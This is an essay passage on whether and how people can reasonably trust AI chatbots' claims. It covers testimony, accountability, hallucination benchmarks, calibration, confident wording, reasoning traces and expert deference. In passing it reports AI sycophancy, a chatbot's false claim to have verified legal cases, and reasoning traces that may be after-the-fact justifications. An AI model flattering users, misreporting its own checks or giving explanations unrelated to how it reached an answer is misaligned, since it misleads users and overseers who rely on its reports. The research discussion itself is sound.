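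Most philosophers who study trust among scientists agree that scientists must trust one another and not merely rely on each other, according to Koskinen (2023) in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Scientists often can't check each other's work, so they have to count on their colleagues not to fake it. They may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. But many AI programs are so fast and complex that nobody can follow how they reach their results, so nobody can fill that role. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. A specialist can check a particular answer, and an AI researcher can describe when errors are likely, but no expert can vouch for all of a chatbot's answers.

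People can vouch for something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they could stand behind it because they had seen what it did. But they had no good way to predict its effects in circumstances nobody had observed. Scientists who use an opaque program have the same problem.

### Trust without a person behind the words

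Freiman accepts that AI systems have no intentions and can't be held to account, but he doesn't class them with instruments such as fuel gauges. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that philosophers who study instruments ask whether a needle or a light is a reliable sign, whereas someone talking to a chatbot takes in whole sentences and may want to dispute them. He proposed a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", and a year later the term "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a claim, if an AI system generated and delivered it with no human directly involved, and if it strikes the hearer much as a person's testimony would. When a phone reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, the testimony is the brother's. A defibrillator's spoken instructions on where to stick the pads aren't AI-testimony either,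 because someone wrote them in advance.

The condition about human involvement is useful because a hearer can learn from it that nobody chose this particular sentence. The condition about how the output strikes her is less useful. Freiman says that a humanoid robot speaking in a calm voice is more like a human speaker than a text message is, but the voice doesn't make the robot's claims more accurate and may well make the hearer less careful.

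Other philosophers apply the ordinary words to machines because of how people use them. *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* (Ganapini, 2021) describes Billy Wheeler's argument about robots, which starts from the contrast between trusting people and relying on instruments such as watches. Wheeler suggests that if people form relationships with robots and come to regard them as honest or deceitful, robots will in practice be testifiers. He may be right about what people will do, but people can regard a machine as honest when it isn't even accurate.

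C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust also covers objects, because it treats one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's toward her rope. The word "reliance" leaves out this attitude, which matters because a climber who kept wondering about her rope would find it hard to climb. Koskinen replies that whether someone feels trust is a separate question from whether she is justified in relying on the thing. Climbers deal with this by inspecting the rope on the ground, so that they don't have to think about it on the rock face. A chatbot user can similarly test the chatbot on the kind of question she wants to ask.

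Philip Nickel's definition of trust is even less demanding. He holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. A person can trust a machine in that sense without believing that it cares about her.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, turn this approach into a set of requirements. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer builds such systems. Their subject is AI systems that pursue questions on their own and change what other people know. They leave open whether such a system has beliefs or understands truth, and require only that it track the truth reliably. To be trustworthy, it must satisfy three conditions:

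- Competence. Developers should agree on a minimum standard for each field before they release a system widely. It should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognise when scientists have reached a consensus even though a fringe still objects loudly. It should also keep up with events. A system that learns there is a new pope should revise what it reports about the Catholic Church's views where they depend on him.
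- Falsifiability. People must be able to find out that the system is wrong. It should provide a record of the evidence and tools it used, and state what would make its conclusion no longer hold.
- Virtuous behaviour. It should avoid false statements, acknowledge the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

Falsifiability addresses part of TsviBT's complaint, because it would let readers question a generated claim and trace where it came from. But this works only if the record describes how the system actually reached its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer already reached, and in that case asking for an explanation only gives readers more text to check.

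The condition about virtue is the hardest to test. Marchal and colleagues hold that a system which reliably behaves honestly serves the same purpose as an honest person, whatever goes on inside it. But an honest person is useful partly because she stays honest in situations where nobody has observed her. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that present systems pursue accuracy largely as a means to an end, such as satisfying a reward signal in training. A system that gives honest answers because its trainers rewarded them may give different ones where honesty isn't rewarded. They could reply that testers should cover more situations, and that people also infer a person's good character from her conduct. Both points are fair, but testers can't cover every situation, so whatever lies behind the behaviour still matters as evidence of what the system will do next.

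### When nobody answers for a claim

A thermometer that reads 39°C gives a mother an excellent reason to think her child has a fever, even though it has asserted nothing and nobody can hold it responsible. This is the simplest counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's view that when nobody is responsible for a claim, the hearer loses evidence and not only someone to blame.

Sparrow and Flenady would answer that somebody, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, vouched for the thermometer before she bought it. That is usually true. But suppose a hiker finds an unmarked thermometer in an abandoned hut. She tries it in melting ice and boiling water, compares it with her own for a week, and finds it right every time. She can believe its readings, even though she doesn't know who made it and nobody has promised her anything. Sparrow and Flenady could say that she now vouches for it herself, since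 they allow someone to vouch for a machine based on observing it over time. If that is all vouching takes, anyone who has tested a machine can vouch for it, and the evidence comes from the tests.

An anonymous encyclopedia entry is a harder case, because people who sign their work may take more care over it. Suppose that 2% of statements in signed entries are wrong, compared with 5% in unsigned ones. A reader should then be 98% confident of an ordinary statement in a signed entry but only 95% confident of one in an unsigned entry. The missing signature matters here because it removes some accountability. But the 5% error rate already includes that effect, so a reader who knows the rate has no reason to lower her confidence further for the lack of a signature. If volunteers check the unsigned entries more thoroughly than editors check the signed ones, the unsigned entries could even be more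 reliable.

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together, is told they are, and tells her patient so without mentioning the chatbot. She has made the claim her own, and he can complain about her or sue her if it is wrong. How much this improves his evidence depends on how well she checks the answer. If the chatbot answers 95% of such questions correctly and she passes on every answer, then 95% of what she tells her patients is right. If instead she checks each answer, catches four out of five errors, and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers, then out of 1,000 answers she passes on 931 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so almost 99% of what she tells her patients is right.

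She is equally responsible in both cases, so responsibility alone can't explain the difference. It does give her a motive to check, and a patient who knows nothing else about her can reasonably take that into account. But the motive helps only if she can check. Sparrow and Flenady worry that people will hold someone responsible for machine outputs she cannot verify. This would be unfair to her and would not make what her patients hear more accurate.

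A commenter on TsviBT's essay described a fantasy role-playing game in which the players' characters worked together on a logic puzzle. The characters had no reputations to lose and the players were only acting, but they still solved the puzzle.

When nobody is accountable for a claim, a hearer loses evidence if accountability would have made the source more careful or given her someone to question. Otherwise she loses only someone to blame. That is still a serious loss for a patient who has taken the wrong drug and wants compensation, or wants to keep it from happening to anyone else.

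The assurance view can still hold despite all this if it is about what speakers owe their hearers. A woman whose brother and thermometer are each right 95% of the time should bet at the same odds whichever one she relies on. But if someone asks her to defend a belief she got from her brother, she can send the questioner to him, which she can't do with a thermometer.

### What chatbots report about themselves

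A chatbot's record of accuracy is much harder to compile when its statements are about itself. Petruzella accuses people of believing chatbots about history while dismissing their statements about feelings, and distinguishes four kinds of self-report: statements about the system's limits ("I'm uncertain about this claim"), statements about its dispositions ("I would prefer not to generate this content"), statements in the language of feeling ("I find this problem interesting"), and outright claims of conscious experience. People take reports about limits seriously and dismiss those about feeling and experience. Petruzella suspects that they do this for convenience, because reports of uncertainty are useful, whereas claims to consciousness would create moral obligations.

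A better explanation is that people can check some of these reports and not others. Suppose a system marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain. If 80 of those are wrong, and only 20 of the other 800 are, then an answer it marks as uncertain is 16 times as likely to be wrong as one it doesn't. A user can rely on the marking without any opinion about whether the system feels unsure. Researchers can likewise compare a stated preference with what the system does when someone makes the request. People also reject self-reports that would oblige no one to do anything, such as ChatGPT's false claim to have checked the lawyer's cases in legal databases.

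Reports of feeling are different because even the indirect checks Petruzella hopes for would not settle whether a system feels anything. If a system worked harder on problems it calls interesting, that would be evidence that the phrase tracks something, but that something might not be a feeling.

The same gap exists between one person and another, and people usually cross it by analogy. I am conscious, and you have the same kind of body and brain, so you probably are too. Petruzella regards this as the strongest defence of treating people and machines differently, but replies that biology can't be the whole reason. Most people are less confident that insects are conscious than that mammals are, although both are animals, so they must be judging by features such as the complexity of the nervous system or the range of behaviour. A machine might have something equivalent. This is a good reply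 to anyone who says that no machine could ever be conscious, but it gives no reason to think that any present system is.

Petruzella also denies that dismissing a chatbot's reports of its feelings is like declining to take a mathematician's advice on cooking, because people dismiss them on the grounds that a chatbot can't have feelings, rather than that it has a poor record of reporting them. This criticism is fair against someone who says a chatbot can't have feelings, because she is claiming more than she knows. But a user can apply one rule to everything a chatbot says, and weigh each statement by how reliable statements of that kind have proved. She would then believe most of what it says about the Battle of Hastings and suspend judgement about whether it finds the battle interesting.

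She should suspend judgement about a chatbot's denials of feeling too, since training shapes them just as much, and even a sincere denial can be wrong. Petruzella cites people with depersonalisation disorder, who report feeling like automatons and lacking a real inner life, although they plainly still have experiences.

Petruzella wants researchers to give an AI system's claims and denials the same initial weight and to compare them with its behaviour, design and internal activity. Petruzella also wants them to state beforehand what would change their minds, and to start again when the developer releases a new version. As an example, Petruzella discusses a passage in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 described something that felt like caring how a philosophical discussion went, then listed possible explanations, including that it was only matching patterns in human writing. Petruzella doubts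 that simple explanations from training would predict such specific and self-questioning uncertainty. But philosophers have published a great deal of careful doubt about minds and machines, and Claude wrote the passage while discussing with a philosopher whether AI systems can care about anything. A language model could easily write it whether or not it cared, so the passage is very weak evidence either way.

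### When the choice of words matters

Much of this dispute is over the words "trust" and "testimony". Fricker, Freiman and Nickel could all agree that a station announcement gives a passenger good reason to go to platform 4, that the loudspeaker has no intentions, and that she should complain to the railway if the train isn't there. They would then disagree only about whether to call the announcement fake testimony, a technology-based source or an object of trust.

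Whether people call a chatbot's output testimony or call the chatbot an instrument matters more when they draw conclusions from the label. Tyler Burge, whose view Heersmink and colleagues discuss, argued in 1993 that a hearer may normally accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, because intelligible statements come from rational beings, who tend to get things right. Chatbots produce intelligible statements too, and people who class their output as testimony may give it the same benefit of the doubt. Heersmink and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Calling the chatbot an instrument helps if it reminds people to ask for its record on the subject, but does harm if they ignore a good answer because they think a machine's answers can't be evidence.

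People also disagree about when to use a machine at all. Suppose a program misreads 30 of every 1,000 X-rays and a hospital's radiologist misreads 60. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, the hospital may not rely on the program unless somebody is accountable for what it produces. Someone who cares only about reliability would say the program's better record is enough.

The hospital can satisfy both of them, because it can take responsibility for a reading without having a person make it. It could test the program, use its readings, and accept liability for the mistakes, as it already does for the machines in its blood laboratory. Patients with a wrong diagnosis could then hold the hospital to account. There would also be 30 errors instead of the 60 patients would get if the radiologist had to decide every case by her own judgement.

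## How reliable are AI claims, and can listeners tell the good from the bad?

The hospital could compare its program with its radiologist because somebody had counted the errors each made. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug or a court case seldom has an error count for her kind of question. She may find published tests, but a system's measured error rate can vary widely with the questions used and the way errors are counted. Apart from such tests, she has only the answer, which looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

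### What the tests count

AI researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Anyone who measures hallucinations has to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the AI-comparison company Artificial Analysis, a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The test began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI program wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

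In October 2026 the company launched a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have been wrong on 22%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Which model did better depends on how much a wrong answer should count against it. The table shows what the same answers would have scored under three scoring rules.

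| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

On questions like these, a definite answer from Fable is right about 76% of the time and one from Carbon about 93%. Someone who will act on an answer without checking it should therefore prefer Carbon. Fable gives more right answers overall, so someone who plans to check every answer anyway might prefer it.

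Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right. This rate is easy to misread. Fable's is 69% (22 out of 32), although fewer than a quarter of its answers were false. The rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, and a model can get a very low one by hardly ever answering. In September, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%.

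Scores have risen quickly. When the test was new, in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a net score of 20, with 57% of its answers right, so it was wrong on 37%. The October version is harder because the company took out questions that had become too easy, so Fable's 22% is weak evidence of how often it is wrong on the questions most people ask.

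*AA-Omniscience* tests what a model can recall. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines the code that models write for programmers, which names ready-made components called packages, some of which don't exist. If a criminal publishes harmful code under one of the invented names, people who trust the model may install it. Five models each produced nearly 40,000 responses, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. The best model from 2024 also had a rate of 3.6%. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had stronger models than the ones compared here, so the result doesn't show that progress has stopped.

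Refusals affect the ranking here as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package named. It had the lowest rate per response, 2.2%, because it refused 32% of the requests and a refusal names no packages. Without the refusals, its rate per response would be 3.1%.

The wording of a question also affects how often models answer falsely. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist. Six models gave false answers 33% of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but only 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking what a word means assumes it has a meaning. False-answer rates varied even more between models, from 7% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Google's Gemma 3, both older models. The models that most often declined to explain invented things also tended to decline more often when the thing was real.

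GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, is one of the few of these tests with a human score for comparison. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with doctorates get 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would give 25%. On hard scientific questions, then, a non-expert who distrusts an AI system's answer and looks it up may well end up with a worse one.

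### Do the systems know when they are guessing?

A 22% error rate would matter much less if the system marked its doubtful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions and told it the scoring rule beforehand. Under one rule, a model in effect lost three points for an error, so it did best to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Another rule raised the penalty to nine points and the threshold to 90%.

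The models declined more questions as the penalty grew, but not nearly enough. All four scored below zero under both rules, so each would have done better by answering nothing. Under the first rule, the models should have answered only when they were more than 75% sure, but their negative scores mean that less than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

This is a failure of calibration, and it is worse than a high error rate alone because users can't correct for it by using the system's stated uncertainty. Gemini 4 Carbon's score suggests that some newer models decline to answer much more often. But a one-point penalty discourages only answers that are more likely wrong than right, so a model could score very well under that rule and still guess far too often for a pharmacist's work.

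### Why training produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, would lead it to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns. Birthdays don't, so if the text doesn't mention a person's birthday, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. But a model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like can still write one that gives a date.

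They make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to produce true statements, and the other is to sort a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random errors. Any model that can produce statements can also sort them, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

rate of errors produced ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

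where ≳ means "at least roughly". So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also state false ones. In a simplified setting they show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear over and over, and models seldom get them wrong.

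This result applies only to the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further to be helpful and accurate, and could teach it to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, who first set out their argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), think that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure can then expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from declining. If a wrong answer cost a point, the guess would be worth

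0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and the model should decline. In general it should answer only when its chance of being right is above the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. (The collector deciding whether to buy a painting used the same rule.)

Kalai and colleagues report that on a well-known factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. The researchers also tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who wanted a good accuracy score would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score under every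 penalty for wrong answers.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from tests. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, and a company that builds models can reward them for declining, whatever the public rankings measure. The experiment also doesn't show that developers would build more cautious models if the rankings changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about this research, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. That is true, but a user may not like a system that leaves more than a third of her questions without a full answer, as Carbon did on the October test.

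Developers also commonly show people several answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People can easily tell whether an answer is pleasant, clear and confident, but they often can't tell whether it is true. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite an earlier suggestion that models sound so certain partly because people prefer answers that sound certain.

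People also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite findings that training a model to be warm and satisfying can make it more sycophantic and less accurate. Quiggin encountered the same tendency when Deep Research came to agree with his view of an old puzzle.

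Sycophancy makes an AI's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose a system endorses 95% of its users' true opinions and 60% of their false ones. Its agreement is then about 1.6 times as likely when an opinion is true as when it is false, so a woman who was 70% sure of her opinion should be 79% sure after the system agrees. Suppose also that the system is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, when users don't hint at their views. If she had asked that way and it had given the answer she had in mind, she could be 95% sure.

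### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A user might try to get round these problems by asking several chatbots. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, so they should lack many of the same facts, but they may invent different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and anyone who compared the answers would have seen reason to doubt them.

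This is only one example, but the reason behind it is general. A chatbot making up what an acronym stands for can be wrong in many ways, like the clerk who misprints a lottery number. Two chatbots will seldom make up the same words, so if they agree, they probably aren't guessing. On a yes-or-no question, two chatbots would agree half the time just by guessing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

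Agreement is no protection against a mistake that many people have written down, since every model that learned from their writing may repeat it.

Models can also share a weakness even when they make different errors. All four models in the penalty experiment answered too readily, so a user who asks a second chatbot whether the first was too confident is probably asking one with the same fault.

### When one right answer predicts the next

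A model's score on one set of questions is an excellent predictor of its score on other questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest secret. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99 (1 would be perfect) and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is also good evidence that the models hadn't just memorised the public questions.

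An AI's record on one kind of question is a much poorer guide to its reliability on other kinds than on the same kind. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain one idea but not a closely related one. When Artificial Analysis introduced its test of six fields, models from three different companies led in them, so the best source on law might not be the best on health. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, call this unevenness by its common name, the "jagged frontier", and warn that a user may not notice when she has crossed it.

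A model's reliability can depend on the language of the question. Rathi and colleagues put the same multiple-choice questions to models in five languages. Llama 3.1 8B got 59% right in English but only 23% in German, about what random guessing would get. Poor translation can't explain most of this gap, because OpenAI's GPT-4o got 78% of the same German questions right, compared with 81% in English. A person who speaks both languages well and knows some chemistry in English will know most of it in German too, so nobody would think to test her in both.

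GPT-4o's small gap suggests that better models may be less uneven across languages. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may have closed the gap. But a user who finds a system reliable in English still has to check whether it is as reliable in the language her mother will use.

### Confident words

Rathi and colleagues also studied how models and people use expressions of certainty. They prompted the models to include phrases such as "I think it is" or "I am 100% sure it is", since models seldom use them unprompted. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. The two Llama models' accuracy did not vary significantly with the strength of their wording. When Llama 3.1 8B used its strongest phrases, it was wrong 49% of the time.

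The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, half of them in English, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply but not the answer. For example, a question about the capital of Kiribati might be followed by "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. The table gives the results for strong wording, alongside GPT-4o's error rate when it used strong wording on the multiple-choice questions.

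| Language | People relied on a strongly worded reply | GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues treat the last column as the risk that someone will rely on a confident error. Japanese has the highest figure, nearly 1.6 times that of English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but participants took hedges less seriously in Japanese and relied on the answers anyway.

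The paper concludes that people rely too much on confident wording, but this isn't obvious for GPT-4o. If 89% of its confident English answers are right, someone who accepts 66% of them and looks up the rest may be fairly cautious, depending on how hard it is to look things up. The same person would take a much bigger risk with Llama 3.1 8B, whose confident English answers were wrong 38% of the time. The participants couldn't tell the two systems apart, because both can produce the same words.

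People relied even more on answers that expressed no level of certainty than on strongly worded ones. This matters more than the effect of strong wording, because chatbots normally answer in plain statements. People usually signal when they are guessing, so a plain statement from a person suggests knowledge. The same is true of a chatbot only if it hedges when it is unsure.

### Explanations that persuade

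When we doubt a friend's answer, we ask him to explain it, and a bad explanation often shows that he doesn't know. According to Palod and colleagues, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that when people read language models' usual explanations, they overestimate the models' accuracy. Palod and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of explanation mislead people about answers they can't check.

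The researchers recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each one eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. A fifth saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes out before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

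| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 1.1 |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no trace, and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by just four points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, or the seven-point advantage of seeing both sides. Showing people both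 sides still deserves a larger trial.

The clearest problem in the data is that people reacted too strongly to explanations they liked. After each problem, participants said whether the system's reasoning trace had helped them understand how it reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. The published figures imply that those answers were right about 55% of the time, compared with 44% when participants found the trace unhelpful. Feeling that they understood was therefore some evidence that the answer was right, but it justified accepting answers only about five points more often than 50%, not 37 points more often.

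Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a reasoning trace also lets people see an AI system as something that could judge on their behalf, because it resembles a person thinking. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" create this resemblance, though the text may not describe how the system got its answer. They don't think the resemblance is enough to make people defer, since everyone knows people they wouldn't ask to calculate a dose of medicine. People defer when they also believe that the system knows better than they do, and decades of talk about machines outperforming experts have encouraged that belief.

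This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it goes too far in concluding that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking chatbots for their reasons. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw no explanation did worst, with 54% correct judgements, compared with 60% for those who saw the full trace. A reader can sometimes find a mistake in the reasoning even if the system didn't use that reasoning to reach its answer. But if she doesn't know enough physics to notice a mistake, she is wrong to treat finding none as proof.

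### Letting people see the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people check an AI system's source documents, which are a better basis for judging its verdicts than the system's own account. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read the system's explanation of its verdict, another read its explanation of its level of certainty, and a third got no explanation. All three groups could open the two documents the system had used.

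Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 2, much higher than any in Palod and colleagues' study, or the 1.15 that Bond and DePaulo's figures give for people judging whether strangers are lying. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants used the verdicts. They said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information.

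But everyone in the experiment had the documents, so it can't show how people would do without them. The problems were also easier to check than the physics questions in the other study, and participants who felt unsure could choose more research without penalty. The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is one click away in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence lay behind links to other websites, between 10% and 28% of people followed them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of users who see the summaries above Google's search results click through to check a summary against its source.

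Some participants seem to have relied on explanations instead of reading every document. In the group that got no explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that got them. People who trusted the system more also used the documents less. This would be reasonable if their trust were based on the system's record, but they had used the system for only a few minutes.

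Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources and told participants to consider them all reasonably reliable. Participants tried to guess the sources' quality anyway, often from whether a document contained statistics. A language model can produce statistics as easily as any other text, so their presence doesn't show that a chatbot's answer is reliable.

### Trusting too little

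Participants in Warren and colleagues' study declined to use correct verdicts 27% of the time, and those in Palod and colleagues' study rejected between 25% and 40% of right answers. That was sensible caution towards systems that were wrong half the time, but few people would keep using such a system. If people treated a system that is right 95% of the time in the same way, then out of 1,000 verdicts they would send 32 of the 50 wrong ones for more research, along with 252 right ones. They would do nearly eight needless searches for every error they caught. That extra work is worthwhile for a question about a dangerous drug, but for most questions it is a waste of time.

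Psychologists have found that people reject an automated system's advice after seeing the system make minor errors, even when the advice is better than the alternative. Karnatak and colleagues mention this "algorithm aversion" alongside the opposite failing, in which people stop watching a system and act on its mistakes.

Losing confidence after a single error can be rational. Suppose a new user thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 70% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is a poor one rises from 50% to 86%. But if careful testers had already found it right on 1,900 of 2,000 similar questions, she should expect occasional mistakes and would learn almost nothing from one more. People who react the same way in both cases are judging by the errors they happen to see, which include the machine's but not the ones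 they would have made without it.

It is easier to make people trust a system less than to make them trust it less only when it is wrong. In a study by Jessica Bo and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, several measures reduced people's reliance on bad advice from language models without improving their ability to tell it from good advice. General warnings that AI makes mistakes have the same weakness, since they apply equally to claims a model is likely to get right, such as the capital of France, and claims it is likely to get wrong, such as a minor poet's birthday.

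### Signs that still work

Before reading an answer, any user can ask how many people have probably written the fact down. Far more have recorded the capital of France than the poet's birthday. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a model answering from memory is most likely to go wrong on one-off facts, such as who attended a meeting, what a footnote in an obscure article says, or when a small company opened. A system that looks things up may do much better on these, provided they have been published somewhere it can search.

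Fluent prose is a poor guide to whether an AI's claims are reliable. People who know little about a subject tend to misuse its terms or write vaguely about it, so someone who writes fluently about tax law has probably studied it. Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that users also treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility in AI systems. But grammar and style are the patterns that a language model learns most easily from its training text, so it can write fluently about tax law long before it gets the tax thresholds right.

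Detail misleads in a similar way. A witness who adds that the car had a dented left door seems to have really seen it, because inventing details takes effort and gives other people something to check. A model invents details without effort. When Claude explained PGGB as an investment fund, for example, it added that the fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Each detail also adds a chance of error. If ten details each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

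Readers can learn a great deal by following an AI's citations. But Karnatak and colleagues point out that a list of sources isn't enough, because the user must be able to see whether a source supports the particular claim. If nobody opens a citation, it is no better a sign of reliability than any other detail. The lawyers who relied on ChatGPT's cases had plenty of citations, but the cases were made up.

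Asking the same question again in a new conversation takes little effort and is often informative. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, but gives a different made-up answer each time to the other 40. A user who accepts only answers that come out the same twice will keep the 60 correct ones and reject nearly all the made-up ones. Like asking several chatbots, this catches guesses but not consistent errors.

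The best sign of a system's reliability is how often it has been right on the user's own kind of question, and people are quite good at keeping track of this when events reveal the errors. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always finishes later than it predicts. Its owner notices within a few washes and allows for it. Most chatbot errors are never revealed this way, because someone who believes a false date about a minor poet will probably never learn that it is wrong. She can make up for this by checking a random sample of the answers she already believes. If she finds two mistakes in 50, her best estimate is that 4% are wrong, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 14%.

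## When is it reasonable to defer to an expert whose claim one cannot check?

One can check a sample of one's beliefs about facts that anyone can look up, such as a poet's birthday. This doesn't help a woman whose two surgeons disagree about whether she needs an operation, because she would need years of training to judge the evidence. She can defer, which means letting someone else's judgement settle or guide her own, but she still has to choose between the surgeons.

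Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, returned to it in reply to John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject, does much better on it than most people, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than one's badly misinformed neighbours isn't enough, and neither is a reputation. He considers a novice who must judge between two experts but has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. He thinks she can still look at five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

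### What a novice can look at

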